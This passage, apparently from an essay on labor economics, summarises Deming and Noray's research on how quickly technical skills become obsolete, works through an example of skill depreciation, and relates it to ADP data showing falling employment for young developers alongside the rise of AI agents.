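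In the second case, people stay employed but their skills lose value. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), David Deming and Kadeem Noray used job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly each occupation's required skills changed, and found that they changed fast in technical jobs. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering started with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but it shrank by more than half within ten years, and many moved to slower-changing occupations as they gained experience.

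Deming and Noray explain this by comparing how fast workers learn with how fast their skills become obsolete. Suppose an engineer begins with skills worth 100 and learns another 10 each year. If 2% of existing skills become useless every year, the engineer's skills are worth 173 after ten years. If 8% do, the same learning leaves them worth 114. That is little more than a beginner's skills are worth, and a beginner costs less to employ.

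Experienced engineers aren't necessarily leaving because of AI, since many left fast-changing technical jobs long before agents existed. If skills were becoming obsolete faster, mid-level engineers would probably be hurt, because they have had time to build skills that agents now have. But in the ADP data, employment has fallen most for the youngest developers and grown for older ones.
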